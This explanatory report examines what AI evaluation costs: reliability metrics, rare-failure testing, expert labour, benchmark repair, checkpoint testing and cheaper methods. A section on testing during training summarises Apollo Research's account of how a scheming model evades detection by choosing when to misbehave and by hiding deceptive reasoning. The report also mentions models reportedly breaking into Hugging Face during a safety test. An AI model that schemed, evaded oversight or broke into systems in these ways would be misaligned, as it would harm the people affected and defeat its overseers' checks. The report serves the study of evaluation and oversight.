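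*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all *k* runs. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on an average run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Raising 0.6 to the eighth power would give only 1.7%, because that assumes the model has a 60% chance of success on every task. If it instead has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, the average is still 60%. But the chance of eight successes in a row is 43% on the easier tasks and almost zero on the harder ones, so pass^8 is about 22%.

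More recent tests show the same pattern. The table includes results for two models from the SWE-bench experiment and two from BABA-Bench. It also includes Kimi-K3's result on *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step work with software products, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's combined result on the 107 tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests operations research. The last column shows what pass^*k* would be if the model had the same chance of success on every task.

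| Model and type of task | *k* | Average run | At least one success | Success every time | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail service | 8 | 61.2% | – | under 25% | 2.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Kimi-K3, software products | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 40.2% |
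| DeepSeek V4 Pro, operations research | 3 | about 27% | 43.9% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, patient advocacy | 3 | 52.5% | – | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| Grok 4.6, patient advocacy | 3 | 52.5% | – | 38.3% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 had the same average score on the patient-advocacy test, but Grok passed 18 of the 47 cases on every run, compared with 13 for Opus. The average alone doesn't show this difference, though a gap of five cases is too small to conclude that Grok is generally more consistent.

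In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on GAIA, the web-research benchmark, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, and consistency remained low even in the newest models.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model can therefore score well on consistency by failing reliably, which may partly explain why smaller models often did as well as larger ones. Pass^*k* doesn't have this problem because it counts only successes.

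Testing reliability more broadly takes more runs. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task five ways, introduced tool failures and changed the format of the data the agent received. If they ran each variation once in addition to the five ordinary runs, each task would have taken 12 runs.

Hugging Face estimates that running each combination of model and benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, which is the original total multiplied by eight. Running only the 142 passes in the leaderboard's main analysis eight times would cost about $243,000. By the same method, Hugging Face estimates that eight evaluations of one agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

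Eight runs per task would let the leaderboard report pass^8, but using those runs on more tasks would make its average scores much more precise. On a 50-task benchmark with evenly spread success rates, going from one run per task to eight would reduce the margin of error from ±13.9 to ±8.9 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to ±4.9 points.

### Ruling out rare failures

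A model might delete a customer's files once in a thousand tasks. A tester who sees no such failure in 100 runs has learned very little about a rate that low. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

> *f* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Cost at $3.26 per run |
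|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | $978 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,780 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $97,800 |

If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 4,700 runs and costs about $15,500. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used model. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail 1,000 of them.

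The runs also have to resemble how the model will be used. If a particular kind of request always causes a failure, 3,000 runs made by repeating 100 tasks 30 times will miss it unless at least one of the tasks contains that kind of request. Detecting such failures depends on the number of different tasks, and 100 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

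## What do human experts add to the cost?

Adding tasks makes a score more precise, but someone has to write each one. Experts may also have to grade the models' output and attempt the tasks so that testers know how hard they are. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour. An eight-hour day then costs $800, enough to run GPT-6 Astra on about 245 tasks at $3.26 each.

### Writing and checking questions

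The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath depends heavily on expert labour. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Anyone who checks an answer independently has to do that work again. If each of the 295 problems in the base set takes five hours and each of the 43 research-level problems takes three working days, checking them all once would take about 2,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $250,000, not including the cost of writing the problems.

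Reviewers spend far less time on each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert academic questions. The review instructions estimate three to five minutes per question, and reviewers don't have to solve a question if that would take longer. Three four-minute reviews of every question would take 500 hours and cost $50,000, not counting time spent on rejected submissions.

The organisers discard any exact-match question if a model's answer matches the answer key. This keeps the test difficult, but it can also raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. Faulty questions then make up 21% of the test instead of 5%. According to the instructions, the software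 also sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong, so reviewers have to check that the model really failed.

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to audit benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 137 of 500 questions (27%) from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Some of these flags are wrong, and the two tests differ in more than how their questions were reviewed. More thorough vetting doesn't guarantee error-free questions, since Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

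### The price of unpublished software flaws

Some tests need material that experts sell at a high price. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws.

EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with only 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone wrote a task or ran a model. The purchase may also lose its value quickly, because once the software's maker publishes a fix, later models can learn about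 the flaw from their training data.

One frontier AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but a tester wouldn't know whether a failed search meant the model was weak or there was nothing to find. The search could also harm real systems. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test.

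### Measuring people on the same tasks

A human baseline measures how well or how fast people do the tasks in a test. For RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, Hugging Face counts 71 attempts by experts, about ten for each of the seven tasks. Each attempt took up to eight hours, so together they took up to 568 hours, or $56,800 of labour at $100 an hour. The GPUs would add between $1,420 and $8,520 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

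METR also uses human baselines to calculate its time horizons. Its first time-horizon study, in 2025, used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which would cost about $253,000 at the same rate. Of these attempts, 249 were on very short tasks. Assuming those took almost no time, the other 558 averaged about 4.5 hours each. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded, so each success took an average of nearly nine hours of paid work.

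Failed attempts are expensive partly because METR doesn't use them to estimate how long a task takes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. Successful attempts of 8, 16 and 32 hours give an estimated human time of 16 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 18.7.

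This method may underestimate how long people need. METR's contractors often gave up when they realised a task would take too long, then moved to other tasks where they could earn bonuses for speed. The slowest people were therefore less likely to count towards the result.

How long a task takes also depends on which expert does it. The contractors had an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. An engineer who already knew the code might charge more per hour but finish much sooner.

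**One 16-hour task.** A single attempt costs $1,600 at $100 an hour. Suppose half of the attempts succeed, as in METR's study, and that failures take as long as successes. Suppose also that individual times typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of two. With *n* successful attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by a factor *m* to the estimate multiplied by it:

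> *m* = exp(1.96 × ln 2 / √*n*)

| Successful attempts | Attempts needed on average | Labour cost | 95% interval around 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $3,200 | 4 to 62 hours |
| 3 | 6 | $9,600 | 7 to 35 hours |
| 10 | 20 | $32,000 | 10 to 25 hours |

Three successful attempts still leave a wide range of possible human times, and METR has less evidence than that for most of its long tasks. In January 2026 it said it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In the 2025 study it had measured them for 148 of 169 tasks.

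For the other 26 long tasks, researchers estimated how long a skilled person would need, without a successful timed attempt to confirm it. If these tasks averaged 16 hours, getting three successes on each would cost about $9,600 per task, or about $250,000 in total. The estimates matter most for the strongest models, which can already do most of the shorter tasks. If researchers overestimate the times for the long tasks by 50%, they will overstate the time horizon of such a model by roughly as much.

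Running a model on a long task costs much less than paying a person to do it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the human cost. At that rate, a model run on a 16-hour task would cost $48, and the six human attempts in the table would cost as much as 200 model runs.

Testers can reuse the time a human takes on a task for every later model, but they need longer tasks as models improve. Redwood Research notes that time horizons are doubling every few months. If task lengths grow at the same rate, so does the cost of timing humans on each new task. Three successful attempts at a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, would cost $96,000 on the same assumptions.

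### Grading the answers

Human grading is a recurring cost because each new model produces new work to grade. If an expert needed two minutes for each of PaperBench's 8,316 criteria, grading one agent would take 277 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $27,700, or about $1,390 per paper. Grading with o3-mini instead, at $66 per paper, would save about 95%, and grading with o1, at about $830, would save about 40%.

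Pay can matter even more when experts judge whole documents. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, experts compare models' work with that of professionals. If each comparison took an hour at $100 an hour, getting one opinion on each of 220 tasks would cost $22,000 per model, and getting three would cost $66,000.

Savings from model graders are useful only if the grades are accurate. *OSWorld-Pro*, a paper from NVIDIA (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared people with model graders on 305 computer tasks carried out by an agent. Language models generated the tasks and divided them into subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet and then adding a chart. People checked the tasks and labelled each step of the agent's work.

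For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to redo the work.

Twenty-five people spent more than 5,000 hours on 67,264 labels. A model could grade all 305 tasks for $9.53 to $249.60, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Even at $10 an hour, the human work would have cost at least $50,000, about 200 times as much as the most expensive model grader.

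The table compares the annotators' final labels with those of a second person and two of OpenAI's models at maximum reasoning effort. The first four rows use macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels. The last row shows how often, as a percentage, the grader correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end.

| What the grader judged | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol ($249.60) | GPT-5.6 Luna ($15.45) |
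|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step was for | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Whether the subgoal was possible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Whether the step made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Final result for each subgoal | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |

Both models were nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work, but much worse at judging whether a subgoal was possible. People labelled the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for Sol. More reasoning made this worse, as Sol used that label in 9.7% of cases with reasoning turned off. People also disagreed with one another most often about what was possible and what counted as progress, which suggests that these questions are partly subjective.

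For the final results, Luna was better value than Sol, costing a sixteenth as much and being only three percentage points less accurate. But Luna would give testers much less reliable information about where an agent went wrong, especially about progress.

Small grading errors can add up over a task. The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and a task has 9.2 subgoals on average. If Sol judges each subgoal correctly 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all of them correctly in 57% of tasks. The actual figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. But seven of the 14 models tested scored between 70.8% and 77.7%, so grading errors could change their ranking.

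OSWorld-Pro used Sol to grade all 14 models. Grading cost about $0.82 per task, assuming each model's work was about as long as the work in the human-labelled set. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $0.51 per task to run, grading cost more than running the test. People would have needed about 70,000 hours to grade all 14 models.

Sol gave four Claude models higher scores than itself, which reassured the team that it didn't favour its own work. This is weak evidence, because Sol could have graded itself too generously and still scored other models higher. Only a comparison with human grades for each model's work would settle the question.

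### Repairing a benchmark

Experts can also make mistakes in questions and answer keys, and correcting them after a benchmark is in use adds to the cost. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a full human review.

The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports the results of the repair, shown below. The original totals are the current totals plus the removed problems.

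| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| **Total** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **42%** |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the repair, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. A faulty benchmark can therefore still be useful for comparing models while understating what all of them can do, which is a serious problem when testers want to know whether a model has reached a particular level of ability.

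An automated audit is a cheap way to start looking for faults. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to read each task, its answer and its grading code. In a sample of ten audits from each of six benchmarks, the average cost was $0.40 to $0.80 per task. The cost was low mainly because caching made the repeated input cheap. They estimated that auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost roughly $200 to $400.

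One fault was in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images. A question showed Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asked what kind of building it was made for. The answer key gave "royal palace", but he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that knew this would have been marked wrong.

The audit doesn't replace experts. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had identified independently, or 17 if partial matches count. It also raises false alarms, so people have to check what it finds. In a 500-task benchmark with the average rate of major flags, experts would need to check about 129 tasks. At one hour per task, including any fixes, that would cost $12,900, at least 30 times as much as the audit.

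Faults seem to be most common in the tests that are hardest to grade. The agent flagged major faults in 42% of safety tasks, 42% of medical tasks and 38% of professional tasks, but only 13% of mathematics tasks. But Epoch AI repaired 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, which wasn't part of the audit. Those problems are unusually difficult, and some errors may show up only when someone works through the whole solution.

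Testers may also have to update old results after a benchmark is corrected. If only an answer key has changed, they can regrade stored answers. If the wording of a question has changed, they need to rerun every model on it or accept that old and new scores aren't comparable.

### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so highly that it no longer separates them. How soon this happens determines the building cost per model:

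> cost per model = (writing + human baselines + repair) / (models tested per month × useful months)

Suppose this work costs $500,000 and testers use the benchmark on four new models a month. The work then costs about $3,500 per model if the benchmark stays useful for three years, $10,400 if it lasts one year and $20,800 if it lasts six months. A late repair is especially poor value because it adds to the cost when the benchmark has few useful months left.

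Cybersecurity tests already have this problem. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on the routine ones. Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, warned that scores of 95% might also mean that companies are training on the test. In either case, testers need new tasks, and harder tasks usually require more expensive experts.

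Using unsolved problems avoids the cost of writing an answer key, but these problems can become weaker tests once someone solves them. Seventeen of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős have been solved. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October 2026 had training data recent enough to include the solutions. Later models may have been trained on them, which would leave only 51 problems on which success clearly requires new mathematics.

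An expensive new benchmark may leave models little room to improve from the start. OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours of human work, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, already scored 77.7% at publication. The benchmark may stay useful longer for open models, the best of which scored 55.1%.

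## How does the cost multiply across checkpoints, variants and releases?

A published price for an evaluation usually covers one finished model at one setting, but a developer has many more versions to test. It saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and may sell the finished model at several levels of reasoning effort. It also has reason to test the model with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to see what an ordinary user can get from it, and again without them to see what someone who got around them could do.

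These choices multiply one another:

> total cost = cost of one suite × effort settings × safeguard versions × checkpoints

Suppose the suite costs $3,000, a little less than the Artificial Analysis index cost on GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| What the developer tests | Passes through the suite | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model at one setting | 1 | $3,000 |
| Five effort settings | 5 | $15,000 |
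| Five settings, with and without safeguards | 10 | $30,000 |
| All of these on ten checkpoints | 100 | $300,000 |

The last figure is probably too high because lower effort settings cost less. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task on its lowest setting and $3.26 on its highest. If there were three settings between them and the cost rose by the same ratio at each step, running all five would cost 2.8 times as much as running the highest alone. At $3,000 for the highest setting, the total falls to about $169,000.

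Developers can also skip some combinations. For example, a filter for dangerous requests should hardly change a mathematics score. If the developer ran the suite once on each of the nine earlier checkpoints and tested all ten versions only on the last, it would need 19 passes, or $57,000 at the full price. But it could miss a problem that appears early in training and only at a setting it didn't test then.

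One release can also contain several models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes. At July 2026 costs per task, testing all three at maximum effort costs 73% more than testing only the largest.

### Pythia's 2,464 checkpoints

The best-documented case of testing across checkpoints is Pythia, a set of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed, for a total of 16 models.

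The team saved each model before training began and then after every 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, which gives 144 checkpoints. It saved ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. That makes 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 in all.

Testing the extra checkpoints lets researchers see when an ability or a flaw appears. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Testing only the finished model would have revealed this dependence but not when it began.

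Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that the cost of evaluation "may even surpass those of pretraining when evaluating checkpoints". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text. They cite the Pythia paper for this, but their introduction gives no calculation. Hugging Face later described the claim as the result of an analysis of Pythia's checkpoints, which makes it sound better supported than it is.

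The training records list each model's training time in hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Dividing that time by the 154 checkpoints gives the evaluation time per checkpoint at which evaluation would cost as much as training.

| Pythia model (parameters) | GPU-hours to train | Break-even GPU-hours per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 3.3 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 16 |
| 1.4 billion | 7,120 | 46 |
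| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 218 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 469 |

Running Stanford's HELM suite on all 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, would take more compute than training it. Hugging Face cites an IBM estimate that HELM can take as many as 1,000 GPU-hours on Granite-13B, a slightly larger model. At that rate, testing the Pythia checkpoints would take 154,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as training. HELM took 540 GPU-hours on GPT-NeoX, which is larger than both models, and even at that rate, testing the checkpoints would take slightly more GPU-hours than training.

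The result is largely due to testers using their processors inefficiently. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, while HELM runs roughly 450 million tokens through a model, or 69 billion across 154 checkpoints. Reading a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so evaluation should need only about 8% as much computation as training. In practice, evaluation software often leaves a processor partly idle, for instance when it handles queries in small batches.

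Perlitz and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for a suite as compute-intensive as HELM, but not for every evaluation. The Pythia team used eight benchmarks of mostly short questions, which would take far less time per checkpoint. It published scores throughout training only for selected benchmarks.

Researchers who use the checkpoints also limit how many they test. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models handle words with several meanings, tested all 154 checkpoints only for the smallest model, a later addition with 14 million parameters. For a 410-million-parameter model, it tested 20, or 87% fewer.

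Training the same model more than once also multiplies the number of checkpoints to test. Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model because 25 copies with different random starting points would have cost about $10 million in computing. By 2025 the suite included nine such runs per model, which gave each model size 1,386 checkpoints to test.

### New releases and repeat tests

Evaluators face the full cost again with each new model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top-scoring model had changed 17 times since February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

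The leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about seven times a year. An outside tester who ran the $3,000 suite on each new leader at each of five effort settings would spend about $105,000 a year. If it could also test ten checkpoints of each leader, with and without safeguards, the cost would be $2.1 million a year.

Testing only the leading models would leave out most releases, including some that may still be dangerous. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. A tester could reasonably run a shorter check on such a model, but would have to run some tests first to know that the gain is small.

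A model may also need new tests after its release. UK AISI suggests testing throughout a model's life, at points where the risk may have risen, and gives three such occasions:

- A model beats the previous record on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release.
- The developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding web search, allowing longer inputs or letting customers train the model further.
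- Outside research gives users a way to get more out of the model.

The first of these is fairly cheap to watch for, because the tester can use a general benchmark to decide when to run the expensive tests. The third is harder to budget for because it doesn't depend on the developer. If another company published a much better scaffold, earlier results for every model still on sale could be too low. A developer with six models on the market would have to run the suite six times, at $18,000, without having released anything new.

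The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments are particularly valuable when a model is near or has reached a dangerous level of capability, and when the developer is using new safeguards. Following this advice would limit the most expensive tests to fewer models, but it would still require enough routine testing to know which models are close. Both AISI's criteria and the Forum's are voluntary for developers.

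### Testing during training

Outside testers have usually examined a finished or nearly finished model shortly before its release. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by the independent evaluator Apollo Research, argues that this is too late when the danger is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that nothing it does looks seriously wrong while people are watching, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. A model may not meet both conditions early in training. For example, its written reasoning might openly mention deceiving the graders, and later training might remove the words but leave the goal. A test midway through training could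 catch scheming that a test of the finished model could not.

Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. It adds that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so testers don't know what the right test looks like. If a model hid its goals from the start, neither approach would work.

A second argument for testing early is that a model can do damage before its release, when only the developer is using it. This holds even if scheming is no easier to spot early. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote on X that external deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm, Axios reported. In September 2026 Apollo Research added that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. This is the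 stronger argument because it rests on an event that happened. But the break-in took place during a safety test, so earlier testing also needs secure machines, which add to the cost.

Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, and their costs differ.

Checkpoint tests are ordinary evaluations of unfinished models. If a behaviour lasts for a share *w* of the training run, a tester needs about 1/*w* evenly spaced checkpoints to be sure of testing the model while the behaviour is present. Ten checkpoints are enough for a behaviour that lasts a tenth of the run, but one that lasts a fiftieth requires 50. At $3,000 per checkpoint, testing 50 costs $150,000.

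Testing for rare behaviour costs even more. Using the earlier figure of $9,780 to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, it would cost $489,000 to test 50 checkpoints for scheming that rare.

**Data inspections** cover the examples, tasks and scoring rules that the developer used in training, along with records of the model's attempts. These records are too long for people to read in full, so model graders would do much of the reading. One million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 to read with GPT-6 Sol or $100,000 with GPT-6 Astra, not counting the graders' output. Apollo suggests beginning with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the data used between them. This would reduce the cost considerably, but finding such a pair requires testing the checkpoints first.

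**Process reviews** examine how the developer responded when something went wrong. A developer that retrained the model whenever its reasoning looked bad may have taught it to produce better-looking reasoning. These reviews take little computing but a good deal of staff time, because the developer has to record what it saw and what it changed.

Apollo is "fairly optimistic" about cost because these assessments can run alongside training and needn't delay a release. That would help, since some testers told Axios they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. But avoiding a delay doesn't reduce the cost of tokens or staff.

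For Apollo's first assessment of this kind at OpenAI, six people will work inside the company for four months, and OpenAI will supply the computing they need, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At 160 hours a month and $100 an hour, their time would cost $384,000, more than the 100 passes through the suite in the earlier example. The team will see intermediate versions of the models, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has to agree to the models, periods and questions the team examines. A behaviour that appeared briefly outside the agreed periods could go unnoticed however much the team spent.

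Some of this spending might pay for itself, since an outsider who spotted a faulty scoring rule a few days early could save the developer an expensive stretch of training. Apollo doubts that this will persuade many developers, because they know their own systems better than any outsider and already look hard for faults that make a model less useful. Outsiders would mainly look for problems that developers have less commercial reason to find.

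### Evaluation as a share of the cost of building a model

Even the multiplied cost is small compared with a frontier developer's budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $300,000 test campaign is 0.003% of that. Anthropic would have to run more than three such campaigns every day for evaluation to reach 1% of that spending.

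This comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of evaluation, because the $10 billion also pays for serving customers. Training cost is a fairer basis for comparison. Hugging Face calls evaluation a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, and $300,000 would be 0.3% to 0.6% of that. The list price probably overstates what the campaign would cost a developer that runs its own models.

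Evaluation's share of developers' spending is hard to establish from published accounts. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and remaining costs, with no separate entry for evaluation. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's figures: Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, and 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of that year went on research compute.

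Evaluation during development presumably counts as research compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for only a minority of research compute spending. The rest must include experiments and abandoned models as well as tests, so evaluation could cost much more than the price of a few public benchmarks suggests.

The proportions are different for small models. The 70-million-parameter Pythia took 510 GPU-hours to train, fewer than it took to run HELM on GPT-NeoX alone. One pass through a heavy suite can use more GPU-hours than training a model of that size, even before counting tests of its checkpoints.

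Evaluation can also exceed training in scientific machine learning, where a benchmark may test a design for a model instead of a finished one. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *The Well*, collected 16 sets of physics simulations, from sound waves to exploding stars. A model sees four successive snapshots of a simulation and predicts the next. To test a new architecture (the plan of a neural network), a researcher trains it from scratch on each dataset for 12 hours on one H100 processor, and tries five learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the network:

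> 16 datasets × 5 learning rates × 12 hours = 960 GPU-hours

At $2.50 an hour, those 80 training runs cost $2,400. The team compared four architectures, which would take 3,840 GPU-hours and cost $9,600 if each took the same number of hours. Both costs may be slightly low, because the paper's results list 17 entries instead of 16, and an extra entry would raise the total for one architecture from 960 to 1,020 GPU-hours.

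Hugging Face compares the 80 runs with a single 12-hour run and concludes that evaluation takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as training. This depends on a broad definition of evaluation. All 80 runs are training runs, and four-fifths of them search for a good learning rate, which most developers would count as part of building a model. Without that search, the benchmark takes 16 runs and 192 GPU-hours. Even this shorter version would take a scientist with one GPU eight days, compared with 40 days for the full one.

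*PhysiX* (2025), a later model for the same kind of simulation, moves most of this cost back into training. It learned from eight of the datasets together, in 24 hours on eight A100 processors, or 192 GPU-hours. Training eight separate conventional models, one for each dataset, would take 96 hours on the faster H100, counting only the runs at the best learning rate, and the paper puts the two costs at about the same. The developers can then test the shared model on each dataset with one processor.

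## How far can evaluation be made cheaper?

A tester can pay less for the same runs, give the model fewer tasks, or stop runs before they finish. The first option leaves the score unchanged, but the other two replace part of the measurement with a prediction. Researchers have shortened tests made up of short questions by a factor of 100 or more, but they have usually shortened agentic tests by a factor of only two or three.

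### Paying less for the same runs

Caching and batch discounts lower the price of a token without changing what the model reads or writes. Caching cut the input cost of the 100-step task by a factor of eight, and OpenAI charges half price for Batch mode. Batch mode suits short questions because the tester can send them all at once. It suits agents poorly because each call depends on the reply to the previous one. If each batch took an hour, a 100-step task would take more than four days.

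Testers can also avoid repeating runs that someone else has already paid for. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because most of them publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, wants to make full records reusable through a project called Every Eval Ever. It provides a shared format for results, software that checks whether files follow it, and converters for the logs of widely used evaluation programs. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results.

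Using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would halve the cost per use. The same article claims that this would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined, which is doubtful because the best methods for shortening agentic tests save at least as much. Reuse has a clearer advantage for benchmarks in which agents train models, because there is no general method for shortening those.

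A shared record is useful only if the model version, scaffold and token budget match what the next tester needs. A newly released model has no records. An outsider who wants to check a developer's results still has to rerun part of the test.

### Testing weak models less

Perlitz and colleagues examined how much of Stanford's HELM suite its rankings needed. The core of HELM then had 65,000 questions in 16 scenarios. With a tenth of the questions in each scenario, the ranking of 37 models stayed nearly the same. Their method, Flash-HELM, gives most models a short test and saves the full one for the leaders:

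1. Test the new model on 20 questions and compare it with earlier models to get a rough rank.
2. Allow for the uncertainty of such a short test to find the best rank the model could plausibly have.
3. Stop if a rough answer is good enough for a model of that rank.
4. Otherwise, repeat with 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the questions.

The team accepts an error of four places for a model ranked 20th or lower, three for ranks 10 to 19, two for ranks 5 to 9 and one for ranks 2 to 4. If a model came 30th on the first test, with an uncertainty of four places, it would be unlikely to rank above 26th, so testing would stop.

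The sample sizes seem to be per scenario. An average scenario has about 4,060 questions, so asking only 20 makes the test about 200 times smaller, the largest reduction the paper reports. The team tried the method on seven newer models it hadn't used in the design, and all their ranks were within the accepted error.

The saving is much smaller for strong models, since any model that might be the best gets the full test. If nine weak models each cost a 200th of the full price to test and one leader costs the full price, testing all ten costs about a tenth as much as giving each the full test. An evaluator that tests only frontier models would save little.

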